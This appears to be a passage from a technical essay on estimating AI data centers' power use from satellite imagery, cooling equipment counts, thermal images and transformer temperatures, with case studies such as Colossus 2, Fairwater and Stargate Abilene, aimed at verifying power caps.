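The cooling overhead is greater than 1 because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lights. It is smaller than the peak PUE, presumably because facility power also includes the electricity that the outdoor fans and compressors use. The site in the earlier example, with 100 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.3, would need 110 MW of cooling if its cooling overhead were 1.1. An analyst who found that much cooling equipment would divide by 1.1 to get 100 MW of IT power, then multiply by 1.3 to get 130 MW of facility power.

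An error in the assumed capacity per unit usually matters more than a miscount because it applies to every unit. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the database entry for xAI's second data center in Memphis, reports 121 air-cooled chillers in September 2025 that could support 200 MW, or about 1.65 MW each. Missing one chiller would change the total by less than 1%, but if each chiller could actually support only 1.3 MW, the total would be 27% too high.

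A cooling tower's capacity also depends on the size of its fans. If capacity is proportional to fan area, overestimating the diameter of a 5.5-meter fan by one 30 cm pixel would raise the capacity estimate by about 11%.

Airflow was the main unknown in the heat-balance calculations. Counting equipment avoids that problem because a manufacturer's rating already assumes a certain airflow. But the estimate describes the machine under its rated conditions, regardless of how fast its fans are running when the satellite passes over.

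### Seven towers in Omaha

Epoch AI's best-documented example is the Google building in Omaha, whose seven cooling towers have fourteen 5.5-meter fans between them. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan.

A permit document lists the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. Engineers commonly rate cooling towers in "tons", a unit of heat flow. One cooling-tower ton is 15,000 British thermal units per hour, or 4,396 watts, and the usual convention allows three gallons per minute for each ton:

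144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 MW

The model's estimate is only 0.6% lower. But the permit gives a flow of water, and the conversion to heat assumes that the water cools by 10 °F (5.6 °C) in the tower. The same flow would carry 318 MW if Google designed the towers to cool the water by 15 °F, or 148 MW at 7 °F. The match is good evidence that the model can predict a tower's nominal size from its fans, but weaker evidence about how much heat the towers can reject in practice.

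As a rough check, the earlier heat balance implies that fourteen fans of this size would remove about 114 MW in mild weather at an exit speed of 5 meters per second. Removing 210 MW would require an exit speed of about 9 meters per second.

A larger puzzle is that the cooling capacity seems too high for the estimated IT power. By the formulas above, the 210.5 MW of cooling calculated for one building should support at least 175 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each building's IT power at only 79 MW. With Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.2 for Google, that would mean a facility power of about 95 MW, less than half the calculated cooling capacity.

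The entry gives no reason for the difference, although it lists the cooling model as one basis for its estimates. The difference may partly reflect the fact that the cooling-tower ton traditionally includes heat from a chiller's compressor. If these towers serve chillers with compressors, about 169 MW of the 211.7 MW would be heat from the building. Google may also have installed spare towers or left room for denser chips. Even an almost perfect estimate of cooling capacity here would have led to an IT power estimate more than twice the one Epoch AI now publishes.

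### How accurate the estimates are

Estimates based on manufacturers' specifications can be far off. Epoch AI reports that a unit's actual capacity can be as little as half or as much as twice what the model predicts, depending on the operating point the owner chose. For example, at the same airflow, a dry cooler can shed roughly twice as much heat when its coolant arrives 20 °C warmer than the outdoor air as when it arrives 10 °C warmer. Two identical machines could therefore have very different capacities in Arizona and Norway, or in buildings whose chips tolerate different coolant temperatures.

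Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in its comparisons. It calls its estimates "near-perfect" in the two cases where it obtained a true cooling capacity, one of which seems to be Omaha. In other cases, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of a different kind of reference value, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips.

These results are encouraging, but the test was not independent. The largest error was initially higher, and Epoch AI then tuned the model using both the reference data and theoretical considerations. The range of 77% to 118% therefore partly reflects how well the model fits the sites used to tune it.

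Some of the reference values are also estimates. To calculate IT power from chips, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the server power per chip, and by 1.14 to account for equipment other than AI servers. It considers this method more trustworthy than the cooling model, but the 1.14 factor comes from expert advice and one reference design, and may not suit every site.

A further analysis by Epoch AI suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, the true value would be between about 71 and 140 MW four times out of five. This range is probably a better guide to a new site than the narrower one from the comparisons. Epoch AI's launch announcement had described the margins as "surprisingly narrow", which seems too favorable because the upper end of this range is almost twice the lower end.

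Other evidence improves these estimates. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources, including reported capacities and its cooling and chip models, with the substation as a possible cross-check. The sources gave estimates of 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. A government checking a foreign site might have only one or two of these sources.

### Testing the method at Colossus 2

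xAI released figures for Colossus 2 after analysts had counted its chillers, so the site provides a later check on this method. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* reports 119 air-cooled chillers on August 22, 2025, with roughly 200 MW of cooling capacity, enough for about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors. Epoch AI found 121 chillers a few weeks later and also estimated 200 MW.

SpaceX, which now owns xAI, later reported in a stock-market filing that the site's first cluster had about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI believes this figure covers only the AI servers. Multiplying it by 1.14 gives an IT power of 239 MW, so the cooling estimate would be about 16% too low, compared with 5% if the 210 MW covered all IT equipment.

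The result was similar when the site was much larger. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power. The filing implied at least 830 MW for the servers, or 946 MW of IT power by the same conversion, so the cooling estimate was about 10% too low. Both errors are well within a factor of 1.4.

The analysts could have compared their cooling estimates with Elon Musk's numbers, so these were not blind predictions. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an earlier version of the entry, which had already used Musk's posts as evidence that 110,000 of the processors were running.

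The cooling count was most useful when it contradicted Musk's January 2026 announcement that Colossus 2 was operational as the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling. The filing later supported the lower figure. The site had only about 490 MW of IT power even after the second cluster came online, which Epoch AI dates to about April.

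A data center's cooling capacity limits how much power it can draw for long, because its computers would overheat without enough cooling. This upper limit could help enforce a cap on power use. If all the cooling equipment is visible and can reject only 350 MW of heat, the site cannot run at a gigawatt for long. Cooling capacity doesn't set a lower limit, because a site with a gigawatt of cooling may use much less power.

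### Mistaking dry coolers for towers at Fairwater

All these error ranges apply only if the analyst has identified the cooling equipment correctly. Epoch AI first applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which it recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the fans belonged to air-cooled condensers, which don't evaporate water.

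Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) describes 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 meters) across, on cooling "fins" along both sides of the building. Dry coolers and air-cooled chillers usually have much smaller fans, so an analyst who relied on fan size would mistake this equipment for cooling towers. But over 90% of the site's capacity is cooled by water that circulates in a closed loop and does not evaporate. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, calls the machines closed-loop dry coolers.

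Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives the first building an IT power of 369 MW. If all its heat left through the 172 fans, each would remove a little over 2 MW, compared with about 15 MW for each slightly smaller fan in Omaha. Because dry cooling equipment needs much more air, fan openings of the same size can correspond to very different capacities.

The original estimate was about four times the present one. If Epoch AI's errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with 80% of them within a factor of 1.4, only about one estimate in 120 would be wrong by a factor of 2 or more, and errors of a factor of 4 would almost never occur. The 1.4 figure therefore can't include the risk of misidentifying the equipment.

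The analysts could catch this mistake because it was so large. They could miss a smaller one, such as confusing towers with dry coolers on just one of a campus's buildings. Ground photographs, permits or the company's own description could show which type a building has, but a foreign government might not publish any of them. Vapor above the fans would also point to a wet tower, though its absence proves little in warm, dry weather.

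Fairwater doesn't show how well the method works when the equipment is correctly identified, because Epoch AI no longer lists the cooling model as a basis for its estimate. There is also no agreed figure to test the method against. CRN's *Microsoft Unveils ‘World’s Most Powerful AI Datacenter,’ President Brad Smith Says* reports a capacity of 337.6 MW, while Lockwood suggests that the site is a project reported at 450 MW. SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04*, from a company that sells satellite and drone monitoring, lists 114 MW for the two halls of the first facility. Some of these figures may refer to different parts of the site or to different kinds of power.

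### Buildings with no visible fans

The method can't be used if the cooling equipment is out of view. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings because they show no obvious fans from above. One of the Fairwater halls has its cooling units on the side of the building, and SynMax notes that they leave no large surface to observe from overhead.

The cooling model's inability to size such buildings is an important gap, because the largest site in the database by IT power may well use them. That site is a 1,037 MW Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI recognized another Amazon site, in Mississippi, because the buildings there matched ones it knew from Indiana, which suggests that New Carlisle may use the standard design.

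Capacity can also be estimated from floor area. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) does this for large American data centers whose power capacity isn't available. The researchers used map outlines and detailed images to check that each location was a data center and to measure it. They acknowledge that images can be out of date and that an address may lead to the wrong building on a campus.

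Buildings of the same size can use very different amounts of power. Fairwater has about 111,000 square meters under its roofs, so Epoch AI's estimate works out to about 3.3 kilowatts of IT power per square meter. The Ajman Data Center in the United Arab Emirates has an announced capacity of 100 MW and a footprint of 100,000 square meters, or 1 kilowatt per square meter. The two area figures may not be strictly comparable, but applying Ajman's ratio to Fairwater would give less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate. Cooling equipment is a better guide where analysts can see it, because operators have to add more of it when they install denser chips.

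### Construction at Ajman and a changeover in Memphis

Satellite images taken over time can show when a site gained its capacity, or whether it has any yet. The Federation of American Scientists used such images to study a site in Ajman, where the developer Khazna announced 20 data halls of 5 MW each. In October 2024, Khazna announced that work had begun, and the images were consistent with this. Khazna expected the site to be running by the third quarter of 2025.

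On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and the steel appeared to be only nearing completion in late August. Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures", but its schedule had also slipped, and by April it expected to finish the first phase in December 2026.

An analyst who trusted the first announcement would have credited the country with another 100 MW of computing by autumn 2025, when the building was still under construction. This kind of error is easy to spot in satellite images because a missing roof or wall is much easier to see than a change in fan speed. Images from earlier in construction can also show the layout inside a hall, and so perhaps how many rows of racks it will hold. A party to a power cap would be more likely to understate its progress than to exaggerate it,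 but the construction would be just as visible.

The Federation also examined xAI's first Memphis data center, Colossus 1. Epoch AI's calculations gave a range of about 200 to 500 MW, which the Federation considers in line with a published expected capacity of 300 MW. But almost any plausible figure for a site of this size would fall within that range. The range is also too wide to show whether the site would exceed a cap of, for example, 350 MW.

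The mix of cooling towers and air-cooled chillers in the Federation's October 2025 image was temporary. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* shows that xAI was replacing the chillers with towers. By September 2025, xAI had removed some of the chillers and was adding large towers, and by February 2026 it had disconnected or removed the rest of the chillers. A count of every machine in the October image could have included both the chillers being phased out and the towers replacing them. New cooling equipment therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a site is expanding.

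Epoch AI lowered its IT power estimate for the site from 340 to 268 MW during the changeover and raised it back to 340 MW in November. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of the site's computing capacity, which it put at more than 300 MW and over 220,000 processors. This roughly supports the 340 MW estimate, although that estimate is based on company disclosures and regulatory filings as well as the cooling equipment.

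### What Heim and Pilz doubted

In late 2024, about a year before Epoch AI launched its database, Heim and Pilz raised their doubts about whether satellite images can reveal a site's chips and power consumption. In its reply, the Federation of American Scientists accepts that satellites can't see processors or other indoor hardware, but argues that images can still independently verify visible construction and equipment and support broad estimates of capacity.

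Epoch AI's results support the Federation on capacity, at least where the cooling equipment is visible and correctly identified. They do less to resolve the doubts about chips. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site uses, it guesses the type from the owner's purchases and the site's opening date. It then divides the site's IT power by the power each chip needs to estimate the number of chips.

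An observer who knows a site's power exactly could still be far off on both the number of chips and the computing they provide if they guess the wrong type of chip. Epoch AI's figures imply about 2.2 kilowatts of IT power for each GB200 processor at Colossus 2, and about 1.4 kilowatts for each of the older Nvidia chips at Colossus 1 in early 2025. A site with 239 MW could therefore hold 110,000 of the newer processors or about 172,000 of the older ones. The newer processors would provide about 1.6 times as much computing, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

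The Federation and its opponents hold similar views on power consumption. The Federation describes Epoch AI's results as approximations of capacity rather than measurements of energy use. Because the objection was about consumption, counting cooling units more accurately doesn't resolve it.

### Spare units and unfilled halls

Operators install more cooling than their computers need so that the site can keep running if a unit fails and can cope with the hottest days of the year. They also often install cooling before the computers arrive. Colossus 2 had about 350 MW of cooling in January 2026, but Epoch AI estimated its IT power at only 239 MW, because a large new set of coolers wasn't yet finished.

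Finished buildings can also have empty racks. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the entry for a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, uses a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for racks in the surrounding district. One building under construction there could reportedly hold 100,000 AI chips, so Epoch AI counts about 76,000. But the rate is a district average, and an individual building could be full or nearly empty.

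Photographs give some clues that equipment is running. At Horinger, Epoch AI looks for colored smears on the cooling-tower fans, which can appear when a satellite records each color at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between. It also looks for parked cars outside and condensed vapor above the towers. In March 2026, it saw vapor at one building but not at another that still had a crane over it, and concluded that the second was not yet at full capacity. Such clues can show that some fans are turning, but a building with a few busy racks might look much the same as a full one.

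A site's cooling capacity can imply much more IT power than the site actually draws. Suppose a site is designed for 100 MW of IT power and needs 110 MW of cooling, but the operator installs 20% more in case units fail. An analyst who measured all 132 MW of cooling correctly would estimate the IT power at 120 MW. If the racks were 76% full and the computers in them averaged 70% of their maximum power, the actual IT draw would be about 53 MW. The operator could then fill the remaining racks and run everything at full power, raising the draw to 100 MW, without adding any outdoor cooling equipment.

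## Thermal images of working data centers

A thermal image might show how much of a data center's cooling equipment is working, which an ordinary photograph usually can't. So far, companies and researchers have mostly used thermal images to show that a data center is running or that the ground around it has warmed, rather than to estimate how many megawatts it uses.

### A bitcoin mine in Texas

In December 2025, SatVu published a thermal image, with 3.5-meter pixels, of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. A bitcoin mine is a data center whose computers run calculations to earn bitcoin. SatVu (2025) reports distinct heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and says the image clearly shows which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. The company doesn't say which halls or chillers were active, how warm each was or how much power the mine was using.

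SatVu did not name the mine. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* points out that Rockdale has a 700 MW mine owned by Riot Platforms. Even if the image shows that mine, 700 MW is probably its capacity, and it could have been drawing much less power when the satellite passed over.

The image was at least about two years old, although the release describes the activity as "near-real-time". Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the image came from HotSat-1, whose camera stopped working in December 2023. A single image also can't show how a site's energy use changes over time, which is one of the things SatVu expects to learn from heat patterns.

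SatVu markets its thermal images to investors as a way to find out when a data center goes live (*Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, 2026). This is plausible, since a site with dozens of cooling units should look different once they start up. The company's claim that its monitoring works "regardless of weather" is harder to accept, because clouds block most thermal infrared. SatVu also suggests that a campus running hotter than others is less efficient, but the operator may simply have slowed the fans.

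Thermal images record only the outside of the roof, although a SatVu vice president told Payload that they show "sort of what is happening underneath the structure". Heat from a computer hall may warm the roof's outer surface by only about 1 °C, which is less than HotSat-1 could detect.

### Counting only the warm units

An image like this could still improve an estimate based on counting equipment. If a thermal image of Colossus 2 in January 2026 had shown the unfinished coolers at the same temperature as their surroundings, an analyst could have left them out of the count and lowered the upper limit on the site's power.

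The limit would fall this way only if the operator switched off whole units. If the operator spread a light load over every cooler, they would all be somewhat warm, and the analyst would have to count every one. A warm unit could be running at a tenth of its rated capacity or at full capacity. Wet towers are harder still, because they don't always look warm when they are running.

### A replacement satellite

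HotSat-1 launched in June 2023, according to the European Space Agency. BBC's *HotSat-1* reports that the satellite's camera failed six months later and that SatVu planned to fly a replacement in 2025. HotSat-2 did not launch until March 30, 2026, so SatVu could take no new images for more than two years. Anyone relying on the company to monitor a power cap would have had no current data during that time.

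SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presents the new satellite's first images, which show two oil refineries and a liquefied natural gas plant but no data center. One image, from April 25, shows a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced its first refined products from domestic crude. Thermal images are good at showing this kind of restart because a refinery that has just restarted is much hotter than one that is off.

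SatVu also reports that the gas plant, Gorgon in Western Australia, was running at 50% of capacity. An estimate like this is closer to what a power cap would need, but the company doesn't explain how it got the figure or compare it with the plant's records. It may have counted the plant's hot units. That method could work at a data center where half the halls were off, but not at one where every hall was running at half power.

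The HotSat cameras detect wavelengths of 3.7 to 5 micrometers, according to SatVu's *Unlocking Hidden Insights* (2025). A surface near 27 °C emits about 3 to 4% more radiation in this band for each degree it warms, compared with about 1.5% more at 11 micrometers. But surfaces also reflect some sunlight in this band toward the camera.

The size of this error depends on the wavelength. Suppose a surface at 27 °C reflects 10% of the light from an overhead sun, and the atmosphere absorbs nothing. The surface would look about 2 °C too warm at 4.75 micrometers and about 9 °C too warm at 4 micrometers. An analyst could correct for this but would need to know how reflective each surface is.

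The World Meteorological Organization's database entry *Satellite* lists HotSat-2 as crossing the equator at noon local time, so its daytime images are taken when reflected sunlight is close to its strongest. On the other half of each orbit, the satellite passes over at around midnight, when reflected sunlight isn't a problem. SatVu took its Gorgon image at night. But a midnight image can't show how much power a site uses on a hot afternoon.

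### Warmer ground around data centers

Landsat's thermal images are much coarser than SatVu's, but they are free and cover many more years. A poster by Daniel Friedland and Tracey Holloway on the website of HAQAST, a NASA science team, shows Landsat 8 thermal data from early 2022 for the QTS Atlanta 1 data center. The building looks warmer than its surroundings, which Friedland and Holloway take as a sign of the excess heat it gives off. But a large sunlit roof can look warm whatever is under it, and the poster doesn't include a power figure or a comparison with a similar building without servers.

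Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, looked for warming at thousands of sites. They used surface temperatures from 2004 to 2024 that NASA's MODIS instruments had measured, on a grid of 500-meter cells. Of more than 11,000 data centers, they kept the 8,472 outside dense urban areas, so that factories, roads and home heating would affect the results less. After removing seasonal changes and outliers, they calculated:

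temperature increase = surface temperature in a given month − average over the preceding months

Marinoni and colleagues found that the surface was 2.07 °C warmer on average in the month a data center opened than over the previous five years. The increase ranged from 0.3 to 9.1 °C. The average was almost the same when they compared with the previous one or ten years. They also found an average increase of 1 °C as far as 4.5 km away.

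Marinoni and colleagues assume that data centers may warm the land through the heat they release, but their study design can't separate the effect of that heat from the effect of new roofs and paving. To do so, they would have needed to compare the data centers with similar buildings, such as warehouses, that opened in similar places. Masley, a blogger who writes about AI and the environment, argues that the buildings and their parking lots explain nearly all of the warming.

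New roofs and paving could raise the average temperature of a 500-meter cell by 2 °C if they covered a tenth of its 250,000 square meters and were 20 °C warmer than the grass they replaced. NASA's *Introduction to Thermal Remote Sensing and Applications in Urban Heat Island Mapping* (2026) reports that dense vegetation keeps forested rural land 10 to 20 °C cooler than urban surfaces. If the difference were only 10 °C, the construction would have to cover a fifth of the cell, which is still plausible for a large site.

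The cooling equipment adds much less. The 100 MW dry-cooled site in the earlier example had 5,000 square meters of equipment that was 10 °C warmer than its surroundings. The equipment covers 2% of the cell, so it would raise the cell's average temperature by only 0.2 °C.

Masley estimates that exhaust from a 100 MW data center also warms the ground within 1.6 km, but only by 0.02 to 0.05 °C, because just 2 to 5% of the heat reaches the ground. Even if all of it did, it would supply about 12.5 watts per square meter. Keeping the ground 1.5 °C warmer, as Marinoni and colleagues found at that distance, would take at least 15 watts per square meter.

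Most of the data centers in the study were also much smaller than that, at around 10 to 20 MW according to Judge (2026) in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*. Even if all the heat from a 15 MW site reached the ground within 1.6 km, that ground would warm by less than 0.2 °C. Judge works for Uptime Institute, which advises the data center industry, but his conclusion matches Masley's.

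Neither explanation accounts for the timing. The average temperature jumps when the data centers open, although builders install roofs and paving over months and operators usually add servers gradually. Masley calls this a mystery and suspects that the opening dates are unreliable, but wrong dates would tend to blur a jump rather than create one. The smallest increase, 0.3 °C, is also strange. Ordinary weather can make a month several degrees warmer or cooler than usual, so at least a few of the thousands of sites should have been cooler in their opening month. Part of the jump may therefore come from how the team processed the data.

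Virginia Tech's *Meet the Data Science for the Public Good team for this project* describes a 2026 student project that used a better comparison. The students compared surface temperatures right around each of the data centers they studied in Virginia and Texas with temperatures in rings farther out. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the outer rings from the change near the site, which removes warming that affected the whole area. They found an increase of about 0.35 °C, a sixth of Marinoni and colleagues' average.

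The rings don't remove the effect of the building itself, because the new roofs and paving are near the site too. Even if servers caused the entire 0.35 °C, a 20% cut in their power would change the surface temperature by only about 0.07 °C. Changes in the weather or in nearby vegetation could easily hide a change that small.

### Upwind and downwind in Phoenix

Researchers at Arizona State University came closer to isolating the waste heat by measuring the air instead of the ground. The university's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) describes how they drove cars with temperature sensors around four Phoenix-area data centers, ranging from 36 to 169 MW, between June and October 2025. Several cars measured upwind and downwind temperatures at the same time, so the weather was nearly the same for both.

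The downwind air was 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer on average and up to 2.2 °C warmer. The team could detect the difference about 500 meters from a site's edge. Some of this warming must come from sunlit roofs and parking lots, since the wind also crosses those. But a researcher quoted in the Arizona Daily Star says data centers give off two to six times as much energy in heat as the sunlight reaching the surface provides. If that is right, most of the warming probably came from the sites' electricity use.

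The team also reports that air leaves the condensers (the hot coils of the cooling units) 8 to 14 °C warmer than the surrounding air. The heat-balance examples had to assume this temperature rise, and the 15 °C they used is slightly above the reported range. Rejecting 100 MW takes about 7,100 kilograms of air per second at a rise of 14 °C and about 12,400 at 8 °C.

At these temperatures, hot equipment could also be hard to spot from above on a sunny day. Masley puts building surfaces at 20 to 35 °C warmer than grass in the sun. Fans and casings in a stream of air only 8 to 14 °C above the surrounding temperature could therefore look cooler than the roof they stand on, and the hottest objects in a midday image might be roofs or parking lots.

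### Systems that look for flames

VIIRS Nightfire uses weather satellites to estimate the heat from industrial sites in megawatts every night, but it detects very hot sources, such as gas flares and steel mills, so it may not suit data centers. *Global Satellite Monitoring of Exothermic Industrial Activity via Infrared Emissions* (2023) describes an inventory of nearly 20,000 such hot sites, with records going back to 2012.

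Nightfire works because hot objects radiate at short infrared wavelengths where the ground at night is almost completely dark. Gas flares burn at about 1,600 to 2,000 K. At 1.6 micrometers, a square meter of flame at 1,800 K gives off roughly 20 billion times as much radiation as a square meter of equipment at 37 °C, so the flare stands out even though it fills a tiny part of a pixel 742 meters or more across. The software fits one curve to the radiation from the flame and another to the cooler background, then calculates the flame's temperature, area and radiant heat.

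A data center's cooling equipment is about as warm as the background, so Nightfire would have no second curve to fit. The satellites also record longer wavelengths, at which ordinary surfaces glow. But the example site's 5,000 square meters of warm equipment would fill less than 1% of even the smallest pixel and raise its average temperature by about 0.1 °C. Nightfire treats that kind of variation as normal for land, water and clouds. Even if it could detect the site, it would measure only the small share of the heat that leaves as radiation.

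### Comparing the images with a meter

None of this work compares thermal images with a data center's metered power. SatVu's images may contain useful information about power draw, but its published examples are not enough to tell whether an estimate based on the images would be off by 10% or by a factor of two.

Bitcoin mines in Texas would be a good place to test how thermal images change with power use. Many of them cut their power use when demand on the grid peaks and electricity becomes expensive, which they can do quickly because their calculations can wait. A satellite could photograph the same equipment before, during and after a cut, and the mine's meter would record its power use each time. A nearby building with no computers would show how much of any temperature change came from the sun or wind.

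The main practical problem is timing, because summer demand in Texas tends to peak in the late afternoon or evening, while HotSat-2 passes at around noon and midnight. NASA's ECOSTRESS instrument on the International Space Station passes at varying times of day, and NASA JPL has published an image it took of Los Angeles at about 8:45 p.m. But NASA's *Surface Thermal Properties Data Access and Tools* lists ECOSTRESS temperature maps at 70 meters per pixel, so each pixel covers as much ground as 400 of HotSat-2's. It would be simpler to pay a mine to reduce its power at noon or midnight when the sky is clear.

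A complete shutdown would be the easiest change to see, because the exhaust would cool by several degrees. If the fans kept running at the same speed, a 20% power cut would cool the exhaust by only 2.8 °C if it started 14 °C above the surrounding air, and by 1.6 °C if it started 8 °C above. These changes are close to the 2 °C that HotSat-1 could detect, although averaging over many pixels might help. The mine should therefore run at several levels, such as 25, 50, 75 and 100% of full power, once by switching off whole buildings and once by reducing power evenly across the site. Each level should last several hours, since transformers and roofs cool slowly.

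The analysts should give their estimates in megawatts before they see the meter readings. They could fit a model to some of the images and test it on the rest. About 30 test images would be enough to measure the typical error to within roughly 13%, if the errors were independent. For example, if the typical error were 20 MW, they would measure it as about 17 to 23 MW.

A model that worked at one mine might still fail elsewhere, as Climate TRACE's model did at some power plants outside its training set. The analysts should repeat the test at a second mine with different cooling equipment, without refitting the model, and then at an AI data center. Many mines blow outdoor air straight past their computers, so their exhaust may respond differently to a change in load than the exhaust from a liquid-cooled AI site with variable-speed fans.

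## Substations, power lines and on-site generators

An observer can also estimate a site's power from the equipment that supplies it. Apart from short-term battery storage, all of the site's power must come through a substation or from on-site generators. This equipment limits how much power the site can draw, and transformers get warmer as their load rises.

### What lines and transformers can carry

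The power that a high-voltage line delivers is:

power = √3 × voltage × current × power factor

The voltage is measured between any two of the line's three conductors. The power factor, usually close to 1, accounts for current that flows back and forth without delivering energy. At a power factor of 1, a 220-kilovolt line carrying 500 amperes delivers about 190 MW, and a 110-kilovolt line at the same current delivers half that.

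Higher voltages need longer insulators and wider gaps between conductors, so a good image can narrow down a line's voltage. The maximum current a line can carry depends largely on conductor thickness, which is much harder to see. A 3 cm thick conductor covers only a tenth of the width of a 30 cm pixel.

Manufacturers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which become megawatts when multiplied by the power factor. Three 100 MVA transformers could deliver 285 MW at a power factor of 0.95. But operators often install a spare in case one fails. If one of the three is a spare, the site may need only 190 MW, and an analyst who counted all three would overestimate its capacity by 50%.

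A transformer's rating isn't a strict upper limit either. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Power Transformers, Part 7* (2009) reprints the 2005 edition of IEC 60076-7, an international guide to loading transformers. The guide allows transformers of up to 100 MVA to carry 1.5 times their rated current for part of the day, and larger ones 1.3 times, if they stay within temperature limits and are under less thermal stress during the rest of the day.

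At Colossus 1 in Memphis, the local utility labeled one substation as 8 MW and the site of a future one as 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists noticed a third substation about as large as the second and inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. That estimate matched the additional 150 MW the utility had said it would provide. But the inference depended on knowing the capacity of a similar substation nearby, and an observer of a foreign site might not have that information.

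### Six estimates for Stargate Abilene

Epoch AI chose 147 MW per building for Stargate Abilene from six estimates ranging from 139 to 190 MW, based partly on the site's substations and gas turbines. The highest estimate is 29% above that figure and the lowest is 5% below it. An analyst with only one of the six sources could therefore have ended up well above Epoch AI's figure, though no public meter reading shows which estimate is closest. Agreement among sources is weaker evidence if some repeat the same design figure, as a permit and a company announcement might.

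Backup generators can provide another estimate of a site's peak power, because operators often install enough to cover it. American air-quality permits often list how many generators a site has and how much power each can supply. But Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. Where it is lower, counting generators would underestimate the site's peak power.

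### Reading a transformer's load from its temperature

Large transformers usually sit in a tank of oil, which carries heat from the windings to radiators on the outside. Some of the heat comes from magnetizing the core and hardly depends on the load. The rest comes from current in the windings and rises with the square of that current. Once the temperature has settled, IEC 60076-7 relates the two like this:

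oil temperature rise = rise at full load × [(1 + R × K²) ÷ (1 + R)]ˣ

The temperature rise is how much warmer the oil at the top of the tank is than the outdoor air. K is the load as a share of the rated current, R is the ratio of load-dependent losses at full load to the constant losses, and x describes how the temperature responds to the total losses.

The standard's example values for large transformers without oil pumps include a loss ratio of 6 and an exponent of 0.8. At half load, the term in brackets is then 2.5 ÷ 7, or 0.357, and raising it to the power 0.8 gives 0.439. If the oil is 50 °C warmer than the air at full load, it is 0.439 × 50 °C, or about 22 °C, warmer at half load.

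| Load | Oil temperature above outdoor air |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10.5 °C |
| 25% | 13.6 °C |
| 50% | 21.9 °C |
| 75% | 34.3 °C |
| 100% | 50.0 °C |

Measuring transformer temperatures is a promising way to estimate power draw. All the electricity from the grid passes through the transformers, and an analyst could add up their loads without knowing the airflow through the cooling equipment. Spare transformers complicate this estimate less than an estimate of capacity, because a spare that carries part of the load will be warmer than an idle one, and the analyst can count its share.

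The estimate is more accurate at high loads. For a transformer at half its rating, an error of 2 °C in the temperature rise would put the estimate at about 45 or 55% of the rating. At a quarter of its rating, the same error would give anything from about 15 to 32%.

The analyst would also have to know the rise at full load, which differs between transformers. Elders (2015), in *Technical note on calibration of IEC60076-7 model performance*, fitted the formula to a transformer at a British substation. The network operator had moved extra load onto it for three and a half days, and its load reached 121% of its rating. Elders found a full-load rise of 44.3 °C, while the standard's example uses 52 °C. An analyst who used 52 °C for this transformer would estimate its load at 42% of its rating when it was 50%, or 89% when it was 100%.

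Even with a sensor on the transformer, Elders got readings that were hard to interpret. Six times during the test, the temperature jumped or fell by 4 to 11 °C within ten minutes, with no change in load that could explain it. Elders suspects a measurement fault or a change in how the oil flowed past the sensor. A thermal camera would also be limited to measuring the outside of the tank and radiators, which are cooler than the oil, and a satellite's pixels might blend them with the surrounding gravel.

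Oil also takes hours to warm up or cool down. Elders' fitted values imply that the oil completes only about 27% of the resulting temperature change in the first hour after a change in load. An image therefore reflects the load over the past several hours, which is useful for estimating energy but can be misleading after a big change in load.

A test in the standard shows how large this error can be. A 250 MVA transformer ran at 150% of its rated current for over two hours, then at 30% for three and a half hours. At the end, the oil was still at 46.8 °C, although the standard's method, using that transformer's own characteristics, predicted 35.3 °C. An analyst who assumed the temperature had settled would have estimated the load at 69% instead of 30%. A later edition, IEC (2018), revised the thermal models.

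### Fans, sun and indoor substations

Many transformers have fans that blow air over their radiators when the load is high. Suppose a transformer can carry 60 MVA with its fans off and 100 MVA with them on. If its oil is 52 °C warmer than the air at the full rating in both cases, as in the standard's examples, an observer who measures that difference would need to know whether the fans were running to tell which load it was carrying. Dry coolers present a similar problem.

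Sunshine warms the tank and wind cools it. The standard has no weather correction for small transformers because the weather is too unpredictable. If the sun warmed the surface of the example transformer by 5 °C, a load of 50% would look like 61%. A calm night would be the best time to take an image.

Some substations are indoors, where a satellite may see only a roof, although an observer could still measure the radiators if they stand outside the building. Epoch AI reports that indoor substations are common in China, and the Federation found them in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates. The air indoors is also warmer. By the standard's rule of thumb, enclosure air that is 10 °C warmer than the outside air makes the oil about 5 °C warmer at the same load.

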